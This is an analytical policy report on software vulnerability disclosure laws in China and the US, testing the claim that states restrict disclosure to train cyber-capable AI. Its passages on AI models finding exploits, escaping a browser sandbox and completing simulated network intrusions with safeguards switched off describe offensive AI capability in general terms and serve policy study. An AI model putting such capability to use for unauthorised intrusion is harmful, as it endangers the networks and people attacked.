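# Vulnerability Disclosure Rules and State Competition in AI-Enabled Cyber Capability

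## Software vulnerabilities, their disclosure, and the claim about AI

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw in software or hardware, usually first to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the product) and later to the public, so that someone can fix it before others abuse it. Governments need these fixes to protect their own networks, but their intelligence and military services can use unfixed flaws to break into other people's networks. Some states therefore impose mandatory reporting, a legal duty to tell a government body about a flaw, and some also limit what a finder may publish. A government may also choose retention, which means keeping a flaw secret instead of telling the vendor.

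AI systems that find software flaws by themselves have raised a new suspicion about disclosure rules. This suspicion, which this report calls the training claim, is that a government restricts disclosure to build its own cyber-capable AI, meaning an AI system that can find vulnerabilities, write attack code or carry out intrusions with little human help. The question arises mainly about China, whose rules send vulnerability reports to the state early, but it applies to any government that collects such reports.

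### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software or hardware do what its owner does not intend. For example, a program that opens image files might set aside memory for a title of 256 characters but never check the title's length. A longer title would overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chose the extra characters carefully could make the machine run their own instructions. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the doctored image, or the code that produces it, is an exploit. A patch is the vendor's correction, which in this case might be one added line of code.

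Suppose a researcher outside the company finds the missing check, either by reading the code or by feeding the program thousands of malformed images until it crashes. She reports it to the vendor, often with a small exploit to prove that the crash matters. The vendor's engineers reproduce the problem, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything else in the program. Around the day the patch comes out, the flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry with a standard identifier in the international list. The vendor or an outside security research group typically issues the record, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. Most records carry a severity score from 0 to 10, with 9 and above rated critical. They also have a publication date and usually name the finder, so economists such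 as Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, can use the list to study who finds flaws and where.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Installation is often the slowest stage, and many machines stay open to a known flaw for months or years. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from an AI policy think tank, points to hospitals and utilities that cannot easily take systems offline for an update. It cites a survey of 150 respondents who run industrial control equipment, in which only 15% of organisations applied patches at least monthly.

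Before a patch exists, the flaw in the example is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers can use before its vendor knows of it or has a fix. Once patched, it becomes an "n-day", which attackers can still use against anyone who has not updated. Definitions of "zero-day" vary, which affects the statistics. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on findings by Google's threat analysts, reserves the term for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor learns of them, while Mosk counts flaws already under attack on the day of publication. Both of these narrower definitions depend on somebody noticing an attack, so the counts omit flaws that a government holds or uses without detection.

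### Coordinated disclosure, bounties and the two effects of publication

The researcher could have published the flaw at once or sold it to a broker. Instead, she told the vendor, which is the first step in coordinated disclosure. The researcher then allows a set time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing. The delay keeps attackers from learning of the flaw while no remedy exists. The deadline puts pressure on the vendor, who would have little reason to hurry if he could postpone publication indefinitely.

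Large vendors pay for each valid vulnerability report through bug bounty programmes. Some researchers instead submit their findings to a coordinator, such as the Zero Day Initiative, which passes them on to vendors. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. Because these researchers receive their reward only when a finding is published, a rule that delays or blocks publication also changes how attractive a country's products are to search. For critical flaws in open-source software, whose maintainers can pay little or nothing, IAPS judges that financial incentives favour selling to brokers, criminals or states.

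Publication helps defenders by giving administrators a reason to install a patch promptly. It also lets other software makers check whether they copied the same faulty component, and security teams search their logs for past attacks. But attackers read the same notices. They can compare the old version of a program with the patched one to find what changed, then write an exploit that works against anyone who has not yet updated. Mosk cites earlier research by Bilge and Dumitras in which attacks on a vulnerability could rise by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. According to IAPS, the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. That average covers only flaws with a recorded exploit, so it does not mean that a typical published flaw is attacked within a day.

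AI developers can also use public vulnerability data. Anyone can download the CVE list, as Epoch AI does, and the patches to open-source programs, so a laboratory in any country can train a model on them. To gain an advantage from vulnerability data, a government would need data that its rivals lack or at least get later, which is why the training claim seems plausible at first.

### What AI changed in 2026

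AI was a minor source of vulnerability reports until recently. According to IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, at Google's Project Zero, and the AI discoveries reported through most of 2025 numbered in the single or double digits. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 flaws in open-source software. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Given a program and a short instruction, this model searches the code for likely weak points, tests each one, and reports what it finds with a working exploit. In one assessment it chained four vulnerabilities to escape a web browser's sandbox and gain higher privileges on the operating system, work that Anthropic says would have taken experts weeks. The ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy; Mosk notes that Anthropic did not train the model for this purpose.

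Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations early access for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and set aside another $4 million for groups that work on open-source security. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare,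 according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also restricted access to later versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

Firms in China and Russia could never join. Their exclusion predates the model because Anthropic does not offer its services in either country. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies majority-owned by entities in places such as China, wherever they operate. Independent bug hunters, including Americans, also had no access at launch. Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control imposed by a private company, and estimates that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

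The number of new CVE records more than doubled, from 47,801 in 2025 to 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's summed monthly figures. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report that the 2026 count passed 100,000 on 13 November. Most of the rise came in the second half of the year, as the monthly count grew from 7,815 in June to 17,223 in November. The additional flaws do not look trivial by their official scores, with 48% of January's records and 46% of November's rated high or critical.

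These totals are an imperfect measure of what AI has found. They count flaws by publication date, not discovery date, and they change when an issuer changes its publishing practices. For example, the Linux project gained authority to issue its own records in February 2024 and then published thousands for minor-version bug fixes. The totals also omit flaws that have been found but not yet published. Anthropic's early partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, most of them still undisclosed at the time, and the company now says the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and patching them. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly release.

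Besides finding a flaw, an attacker has to get a foothold, move from machine to machine and reach something of value. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In April it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. By December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they succeeded in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

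Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

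The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal with a public account would still face the safeguards, but a government running its own model could switch them off. For competition between states, the lack of defenders and the head start are therefore more serious limitations of the test than the disabled safeguards.

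### The five links of the training claim

A government that wanted a model of this kind could go about it in several ways, and collecting unpublished vulnerabilities is only one of them. The training claim concerns that one. Spelled out, it is a chain of five statements:

1. The government restricts the publication of vulnerabilities.
2. The government receives the reports.
3. It uses them for attack.
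4. It uses them to train AI.
5. It restricted publication for the sake of that training.

The full chain requires all five statements to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. For illustration, if each statement were 80% likely given the ones before it, the full chain would be about 33% likely (0.8^5). A narrower version could drop only the statement about attack use, since a state might train a model on reports that it never used in an operation. That statement belongs in the chain because attack use would show that the reports reach offensive services, the most likely users of such a model.

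Laws and regulations are the obvious evidence on restricted publication, together with signs of enforcement such as fines or suspended partnerships. Public databases can show whether practice matches the rules. According to Mosk, if China tightened its restrictions, the data would show Chinese firms publishing fewer of their own flaws. Independent issuers abroad, who do not need the vendor's cooperation, would publish a larger share of the flaws in Chinese products. This pattern could establish that less is being published, but not why.

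Whether the state receives vulnerability reports depends partly on which body the law names to receive them, how soon they are due, and who else may see them. The deadline matters because an agency that learns of a flaw only after a patch is released cannot use it against an up-to-date machine. Official notices, lists of contributing companies, and contracts between agencies can show where reports go after they arrive.

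IAPS writes that China has a pipeline that brings newly discovered vulnerabilities to the state, which either reports them to developers or keeps them for offensive operations. The claims that the state receives vulnerabilities and that it uses them in attacks need separate evidence. For attacks, investigators might find that a state-linked group exploited a flaw after the government had received the report and before the public knew. Leaked files or an indictment might provide more evidence. Timing alone wouldn't prove that the group learned of the flaw through the government, because it could have found the flaw itself or bought it. How plausible these explanations are depends on the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else independently finds a vulnerability that is still secret.

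The best evidence that vulnerability reports were used to train a model would be internal, such as a contract to turn the reports into a dataset, a technical paper from a state-linked laboratory describing its data, or an engineer's testimony. The behaviour of a finished model is weaker evidence. If a model produced an exploit for an unpublished flaw, its developers might have trained it on a secret report, but a capable model could also have found the flaw unaided, as Mythos Preview has done thousands of times. Evidence about other kinds of training data can also be mistaken for evidence about vulnerability reports. IAPS relays a warning from experts that Chinese cyber ranges, where operators practise attacks against critical infrastructure, could generate training data for automated attacks. That data would be logs of exercises, not the reports that companies and researchers submit under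 a disclosure rule.

Purpose is the hardest to establish, since a state can find a use for reports that it began to collect for other reasons. Drafting papers, internal instructions and officials' explanations would be direct evidence of purpose, while dates are indirect evidence. Lawmakers who wrote a rule well before 2024, when an AI model first found an unknown flaw, would have needed unusual foresight to write it for AI. A rule tightened soon after April 2026 would fit the training claim better. It would also fit a defensive motive, because a government that expected many AI-found flaws might delay publication to give its own banks and hospitals time to patch.

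The training claim is distinct from a similar one, in which AI finds a flaw and the law obliges the finder to report it to the state. The report is then an output of AI rather than training data. Mosk names DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Qihoo as sources of models that Chinese firms could use for their own defence. If a company under mandatory reporting runs such a model over its code and finds fifty flaws, the government may receive fifty reports, even if none is ever used for training. Under an existing reporting law, one would therefore expect reports to jump after the release of a better model, whatever lawmakers intended. The state could also use reports of AI-found flaws to train the next model, but evidence that AI companies send their findings to the government would establish only the reporting, not the training.

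## China's reporting rules and where the reports go

On 12 July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. Most of the suspicion about China starts from these rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) supervises the system and runs the database that receives the reports. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, coordinates the work. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles crimes that exploit vulnerabilities.

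### What vendors must report

Article 7 puts the reporting duty on "network product providers", the companies that supply hardware or software. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must verify it, judge how far the harm could spread and organise a fix. Within two days, it must also report the flaw to the industry ministry's database. It must warn customers who need to update and, if the flaw is in a component from another supplier, tell that supplier.

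Vendors can rarely produce a patch within two days, so the ministry will usually learn of a flaw before it is fixed. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites an average of nine days between report and patch in 2018–2019. At that pace, the ministry would learn of a flaw about a week before the patch came out. If a vendor took the full 90 days common in coordinated disclosure, the ministry would know nearly three months ahead. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes the rules as giving the state "first access" to zero-days. "Early access" would be more accurate, since a vendor that hears from an outside researcher still knows before the ministry does.

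The duty extends to foreign companies that do business in China. *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, counts the Chinese subsidiaries of US groups among those covered and warns of a clash with American export rules. Those rules can require a company to get a licence before it shares vulnerability information, and it could hardly get one within two days. Compliance seems to be uneven. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms on a list of companies that report flaws in their own industrial control products. But in The Record's interview, *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, Cary said he would be astounded if Microsoft took part without some workaround, though he called this his personal opinion.

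Network operators have lighter duties. They must keep a channel open for reports and promptly repair flaws in their systems, but Duan and Xie list no obligation to file anything with the ministry. According to Garrigues' *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products*, another law firm's summary, the category covers any entity that owns or manages a network, which includes most companies with office computers.

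### What finders may not publish

Under Article 9, people and organisations that find, collect or publish vulnerabilities may not publish a flaw before the vendor has acted to fix it. A finder who thinks the public should know sooner must assess the flaw jointly with the vendor and report to the industry and police ministries, which then control publication. The clause sets no deadline, so a researcher whom the vendor ignores cannot simply publish after 90 days, as she could under coordinated disclosure.

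Other clauses require a finder to publish the remedy together with the flaw. The finder may not exaggerate the danger, describe flaws in systems an operator is currently running, or publish any product flaw during a major national event without the police ministry's approval. Article 9 also forbids the release of attack tools. Cary and Del Rosso read this as a ban on proof-of-concept code, the small exploits researchers write to show that a flaw is real. Duan and Xie's wording is narrower and covers programs made "specifically for use in activities that endanger cybersecurity". The authorities decide whether a researcher's demonstration fits that description.

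Finally, nobody may give undisclosed vulnerability information to overseas organisations or individuals other than the vendor. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore report an iPhone flaw to Apple, but not to a foreign government, a foreign security company or, on a plain reading, a coordinator such as the Zero Day Initiative. Within days of the rules' publication, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) judged in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that they block the international arms trade in exploits without stopping reports to foreign manufacturers.

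Some English accounts make the rules sound harsher than they are. The Record's 2021 summary, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, presents Article 4 as making it illegal to "collect, sell, or publish" vulnerability information. Duan and Xie's version prohibits only *illegally* collecting, selling or publishing it. Article 5 requires vendors and operators to maintain reporting channels and keep logs for at least six months. Without the word "illegally", Article 4 would outlaw those channels.

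The penalties depend on who breaks the rules. The table gives the amounts that Duan and Xie listed in 2021. Companies first face a warning and an order to correct the breach, and they are fined if they refuse or if the breach has serious consequences.

| Who | Must report to the industry ministry? | Fine in 2021 | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Yes, within two days | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 10,000–100,000 yuan for the person in charge |
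| Ordinary network operators | No | 10,000–100,000 yuan | 5,000–50,000 yuan for the person in charge |
| Those who find, collect or publish flaws | No, but encouraged | 10,000–100,000 yuan | Suspended business, closed websites, lost licences |
| Anyone who unlawfully collects, sells or publishes | No, but encouraged | 50,000–500,000 yuan, or up to 1 million in serious cases | Detention for up to 15 days |

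Half a million yuan was worth about $77,000 in 2021. That is a trivial sum for a large technology company, so losing a licence or official favour probably deters companies more than the fine does. The regulations take their penalties from the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. A revised version of that law took effect on 1 January 2026, so today's amounts may differ.

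### Individual researchers and the Log4j case

Many accounts treat individual researchers as if they had the same duty as vendors. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (USCC, 2022), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, says that both companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover. In *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations*, Paganini (2021) writes that white-hat hackers, who look for flaws to get them fixed, must report within two days. Schneier applies the duty to "anyone in China".

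Article 6 of the regulations only "encourages" individuals to notify the vendor, according to the English text in *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a page published by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Duan and Xie write that the rules also encourage finders to report vulnerabilities to four official databases. One of the four belongs to the China Information Security Assessment Center, which is part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

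Most researchers' findings can still reach the government, because a finder who wants a flaw fixed has to tell the vendor, and the vendor must then report it within two days. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the rules do not "expressly" require researchers to report, but they call the result a "near total collection" of vulnerabilities discovered in China. That conclusion depends on vendors obeying the rules. The database would miss flaws that vendors quietly patched without filing, flaws in the products of foreign companies with no Chinese business, and flaws that finders kept to themselves or sold illegally.

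The best-known penalty suggests that the authorities expect more than the written rules require. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in a vast number of Java programs. Apache maintains Log4j, and the rules on overseas disclosure allow reports to a product's vendor. The following month the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its threat-sharing platform for six months, saying the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

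Cary and Del Rosso cite the case as a sign that researchers must also report flaws they find in other companies' code, but Alibaba's circumstances make it weaker evidence than they suggest. Alibaba Cloud sells its own software, and if any of its products included Log4j, Article 7 would have required it to report the flaw as a vendor. As a partner of the platform, it had also agreed to support the ministry's work. And the ministry withdrew a partnership instead of imposing one of the fines in the regulations. A researcher with no product or partnership would be in a different legal position, but might well report to the ministry anyway after seeing how it treated Alibaba.

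### Related rules up to December 2026

The regulations appear unchanged. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology law, lists them as in force and records no amendment in its entry *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, also treats them as current law.

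The authorities have meanwhile tightened supervision of companies. A police ministry decree that took effect on 1 October 2026 lets officers inspect the cybersecurity of a wider range of businesses, including software vendors, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026). On 10 November, 18 platforms that collect vulnerability reports from researchers signed a self-regulation pact organised by the industry ministry's database. Its 18 articles cover registration with the government, user management, and the collection, assessment, handling and publication of vulnerabilities. The signatories include Alibaba Cloud and the security company 360, according to IT之家's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). 360 says it has built a domestic rival to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match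 Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The inspections and the pact could both improve compliance by vendors and platforms, but neither legally requires individual researchers to report vulnerabilities.

### From the industry ministry to the intelligence service

Cary and Del Rosso used the regulations, database charters, a contributor handbook and published lists of member companies to reconstruct what happens after a vendor reports a flaw. The report enters the industry ministry's database, the NVDB, which has separate branches for general network products, industrial control systems, connected vehicles, mobile applications and Chinese-made technology for government use. Cary told The Record that the submission form asks for the product and its manufacturer, whether anyone else knows of the flaw, and exactly how to trigger it. Submitters can also choose to upload an exploit. A completed form could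 save an attacker much of the work, and it would be just as useful to a defender who wanted to detect attacks.

The NVDB does not publish vulnerabilities, but Article 7 requires it to share them with a notification centre at the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team. CNCERT/CC runs its own database, the CNVD, whose charter provides for distributing vulnerability data to "technology collaboration organisations". These organisations are supposed to build the data into the security services they offer customers.

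The concern comes from the membership list, which includes the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Another member is Beijing Topsec, a security company that has worked for the Chinese military. Cary and Del Rosso connect the company to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer. A third member, a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, studies both attack and defence. The university has ties to military hacking campaigns.

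Documents therefore support the route up to the intelligence service. The regulations require the industry ministry to share reports with CNCERT/CC, and an intelligence office is listed as a recipient of CNCERT/CC's data. But the study does not trace any individual report along the whole route. How much technical detail reaches the intelligence office, and how long before the patch it arrives, can only be inferred. Cary and Del Rosso also could not establish who has permission to read which reports inside the NVDB.

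The last step, in which the intelligence office passes the reports to its hackers, is also an inference. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with offensive missions "would be negligent" if they ignored such a resource, which is a reasonable expectation about how intelligence services behave. They also point to a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups, which Microsoft thought the regulations had likely caused. In its introduction to the Cary interview, The Record goes further and says the study made "clear" that state hackers receive the reports and exploit them.

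The Ministry of State Security also has a more direct route to vulnerability reports that does not depend on the 2021 regulations. Its 13th Bureau oversees a third database, the CNNVD, which recruits security companies as "technical support units". A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers. Each year it must submit at least 35 vulnerabilities, five of them critical, and give early warning of ten critical flaws that it has seen attackers use. Membership grew from 15 companies in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso add up the quotas for all tiers and get a minimum of 1,190 researchers and 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. These are required totals, and outsiders cannot check what the companies actually submit because the CNNVD's public entries do not credit them.

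These figures affect how much the training claim can depend on the 2021 regulations. An intelligence service that wanted unpublished flaws, for attack or for an AI system, already had willing suppliers. The regulations added the flaws that companies find in their own products or learn about from outsiders, which the older databases had largely missed. Of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso identified on the NVDB's membership lists, 48 also contribute to the intelligence ministry's database, so their reports to the industry ministry may give the state little information that it would not have had anyway.

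Vendors seem to receive less information about vulnerabilities from the system than they give it. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its products to the NVDB but received no reports through it of flaws that others had found. Meanwhile, the number of reports the company got from China fell sharply. This is a single anonymous account, but it is consistent with the decline in what the CNVD publishes about industrial control systems.

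### Hacking contests and the Tianfu Cup

The Chinese authorities had begun to keep knowledge of vulnerabilities inside the country several years earlier. Chinese teams had excelled at foreign contests such as Pwn2Own, where the organisers pay for working exploits and the vendors then fix the flaws. Cary and Del Rosso write that the police ministry banned travel to these events in 2017, and the teams were absent from Pwn2Own in March 2018. Beijing Chaitin, one of the companies affected, told a newspaper that it would prioritise submitting its findings to the intelligence ministry's database.

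The rule the government later published is milder than a travel ban. *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)* (Creemers and Triolo, 2018) gives the text of a notice dated 5 June 2018. The notice forbids participants in foreign contests from handing over vulnerabilities that may endanger China's national security or the public interest. Only people who work on major state or military cybersecurity projects must register with the police before they compete abroad. At contests inside China, participants must report dangerous flaws to the police as well as to the vendor. Since the teams had stopped travelling before the notice existed, an unpublished instruction or informal pressure probably kept them at home.

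A domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, filled the gap in 2018. Its first winning entry was an exploit against the iPhone. The organisers reported it to Apple, as is customary, but someone used it for espionage almost from its discovery until Apple's fix, according to The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, an analysis published by an Australian think tank. Cary told The Record, citing press reports, that the targets were Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The case predates the regulations by three years, but it suggests that an exploit can be supplied to an attacker even when the foreign vendor is notified, so a rule that permits notification does not rule this out.

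The Tianfu Cup hacking contest returned in 2026, now under the police ministry. That ministry already receives reports from the NVDB, so it has access to both the vulnerabilities vendors must report and those researchers demonstrate at the contest.

### The stated purpose, and whether it includes AI

Beijing presents the regulations as a defensive measure. Work on them began in 2017, and the industry ministry issued a draft in June 2019. The draft's first article, in *Translation* (2019) by Stanford University's DigiChina project, says the aims are to have vulnerabilities patched promptly and to raise the standard of protection. The final text also speaks of preventing cybersecurity risks. *Making Reference to 'State Secrets,' China Moves to Restrict Vulnerability Disclosures* (Yin, 2019) reported that a separate draft of November 2019, from the police ministry and the internet regulator,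 would have required those who wanted to expose security problems to go to the authorities first. In response to the charge that China is withholding flaws from the foreigners who could fix them, Beijing says the rules let researchers report directly to foreign vendors.

The Strategist offers independent support for a defensive motive, reporting that Chinese organisations patched poorly before the rules. In 2015 the company now known as 360 examined more than two million websites and found vulnerabilities in 43.9% of them; after it notified the owners, they fixed only 4.7%. In 2019 network security accounted for about 1% of Chinese spending on information technology, compared with 15% in the United States. The government therefore had good reason to make repairing flaws a legal duty, as the regulations do.

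It is harder to see why repair requires a report to the state within two days. Cary and Del Rosso argue that vendors patch too quickly for a government to do much defensive work with a report first, and that leading Chinese companies also have the engineers to patch quickly. The website survey doesn't refute them, because it measured site owners who ignored warnings, not the vendors who write patches. But Cary and Del Rosso's own study offers a plausible defensive use for the reports. Security companies that can read them can write rules to detect attacks before a patch exists, though it is unknown whether the companies have that access. Collecting unpatched flaws in one place also creates a risk for China. Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties, warned in The Record's 2021 summary that any government that copied the rule would build a treasure trove for its adversaries to steal.

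Both motives may be real. The Strategist argues that the rule is defensive but also creates openings for espionage. Training AI would be a further purpose, but the official texts do not mention it, and the 2021 regulations contain no clause on AI. Two newer Chinese databases with AI in their names collect flaws in AI products. The CNNVD launched one of them in April 2026, according to a statement by 启明星辰 (2026), a security company known in English as Venustech that helps to run it. Venustech's work there consists of submitting, verifying and analysing vulnerabilities and responding to emergencies. The other database belongs to the industry ministry. At a press conference in August 2026, the vice-minister Xin Guobin listed it among measures to reduce the risks of AI, as reported by 卢 and 代 (2026) in *工信部：建好用好人工智能产品安全漏洞库*. Neither account mentions using the reports to train a model.

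The dates suggest that AI was not the original purpose of the regulations, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The regulations came three years before an AI model first found an unknown flaw and almost five before Mythos Preview, but China was already trying to automate the search for vulnerabilities. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes China's government-backed competitions for software that finds, exploits and patches vulnerabilities without human help. The first was launched in 2017, the year work on the regulations began. The head of 360 called such technology an "assassin's mace", a Chinese expression for a weapon that lets a weaker side beat a stronger one, and said that vulnerabilities were strategic resources that should stay in China. He was speaking as an executive, not for the government. Officials could have seen a connection between the competitions and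 the regulations in 2021, though no published document shows that they did.

The lack of an amendment since then also does not settle whether the government now uses the reports for AI. The duties that Duan and Xie list bind companies and individuals, and none of them limits what the ministries may do with the reports they receive. If an agency decided in 2026 to train a model on the database, it would not have to change the regulations or announce the decision.

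## Reporting and retention rules in the United States, Europe and Russia

No general American law requires a company or researcher to tell the government about a software flaw. The main US rules cover flaws that government agencies find or buy, and they let agencies keep some of these secret from vendors for use in spying, policing and military operations. The US government acknowledges this practice in a published document, while outsiders can only infer that China does the same.

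### How the US equities process works

American agencies have used software flaws offensively since at least the 1990s, according to OODA Loop, a security and technology site. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and does much of the government's hacking, developed its own procedure for evaluating flaws in the early 2000s. In February 2010, the government adopted the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the first common procedure to include departments with other interests. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. OODA Loop suggests that the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments might want to tell the vendor about a flaw, while the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are more likely to want to keep it secret.

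The public knew little about the process for its first seven years. Dark Reading (2017) reported that demands for openness grew after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked secret NSA attack tools. On 15 November 2017 the White House released an unclassified charter, which The Washington Times (2017) described as the first public explanation of how the government decides.

Under the charter, a vulnerability enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Commercial, open-source and government-built products all count, as do industrial control systems. Badly configured devices don't, and neither do devices that simply have no security features. The charter also exempts flaws that come from outside researchers or from the investigation of an attack, if the plan is to disclose them quickly. The remaining flaws go through these steps:

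1. The agency that has the flaw sends a description to a secretariat run by the NSA, lists the affected products and recommends disclosure or restriction.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object.
4. If one objects, the agencies involved have seven business days to settle the matter among themselves.
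5. If they can't, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. It looks for consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. After a decision to disclose, the submitting agency tells the vendor, within seven business days if possible. After a decision to restrict, the board reconsiders the flaw every year until someone discloses or fixes it.

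A flaw that everyone agrees to keep may therefore never be argued before the board.

The board has ten members: the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. OODA Loop roughly classes three of the ten as leaning towards disclosure and three towards retention, so the other four (State, Justice, Energy and the budget office) would often decide a split vote.

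The charter favours disclosure unless an agency can show a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board weighs four kinds of consideration. The first is defensive: how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and whether users would install a patch. The second is operational: what intelligence the flaw could yield and whether the agency has another way to get it. The other two are the effect on American companies if the government's knowledge came out, and the effect on relations with other countries. The charter assigns no weights to these considerations, so two boards could apply it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same flaw.

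The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can limit how an agency uses the flaw, warn allied governments through classified channels, or give some organisations a protective measure without explaining the flaw.

The widest gap in the process is that the charter allows a contract with a company or an arrangement with a foreign partner to restrict what the government may disclose. The problem had already come up in 2016, the year before the charter, when the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the method for review because it had bought the use of the tool without the technical details. An agency that wants to avoid a review therefore has a reason to buy tools without learning how they work. The charter is also executive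 policy, which a president can change without asking Congress.

### What the published counts omit

The US government publishes very few numbers about the process. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, counting only products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it held them before disclosing them, so the 91% could include flaws that it used for months and then reported.

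Congress later required the intelligence director to report figures on the process every year, mostly in classified form, with an unclassified appendix on disclosures. In February 2025, the journalist Kim Zetter reported on the first such appendix to become public, which covers fiscal year 2023. According to the appendix, the agencies disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public that year, including ten they had first reviewed in an earlier year. Those ten suggest that the annual reconsideration sometimes changes a decision.

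The appendix omits the number of flaws submitted and the number retained, so outsiders cannot calculate the share the government keeps. It also does not give the flaws' severity, the products they affect or how long agencies held them. It would not count a flaw that a contract kept out of the process.

In 2016, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated with moderate confidence that the NSA's stockpile held dozens of flaws. He based the estimate on interviews, public documents and budget figures. Most of his audience at the Defcon hacker conference had guessed hundreds (Fortune, 2016).

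The official figures are at least compatible with his. If the 91% rate still applied in 2023, 39 disclosures would imply about four retained flaws (39 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 43), and a few each year would add up to dozens over a decade. But this calculation applies one agency's historical rate to a whole government's count for a single year, and neither figure includes exempt flaws. A rough estimate is enough to assess the training claim. A few dozen flaws can support many intelligence operations, but they would make a tiny dataset compared with the tens of thousands of records that anyone can download.

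### EternalBlue and the cost of retention

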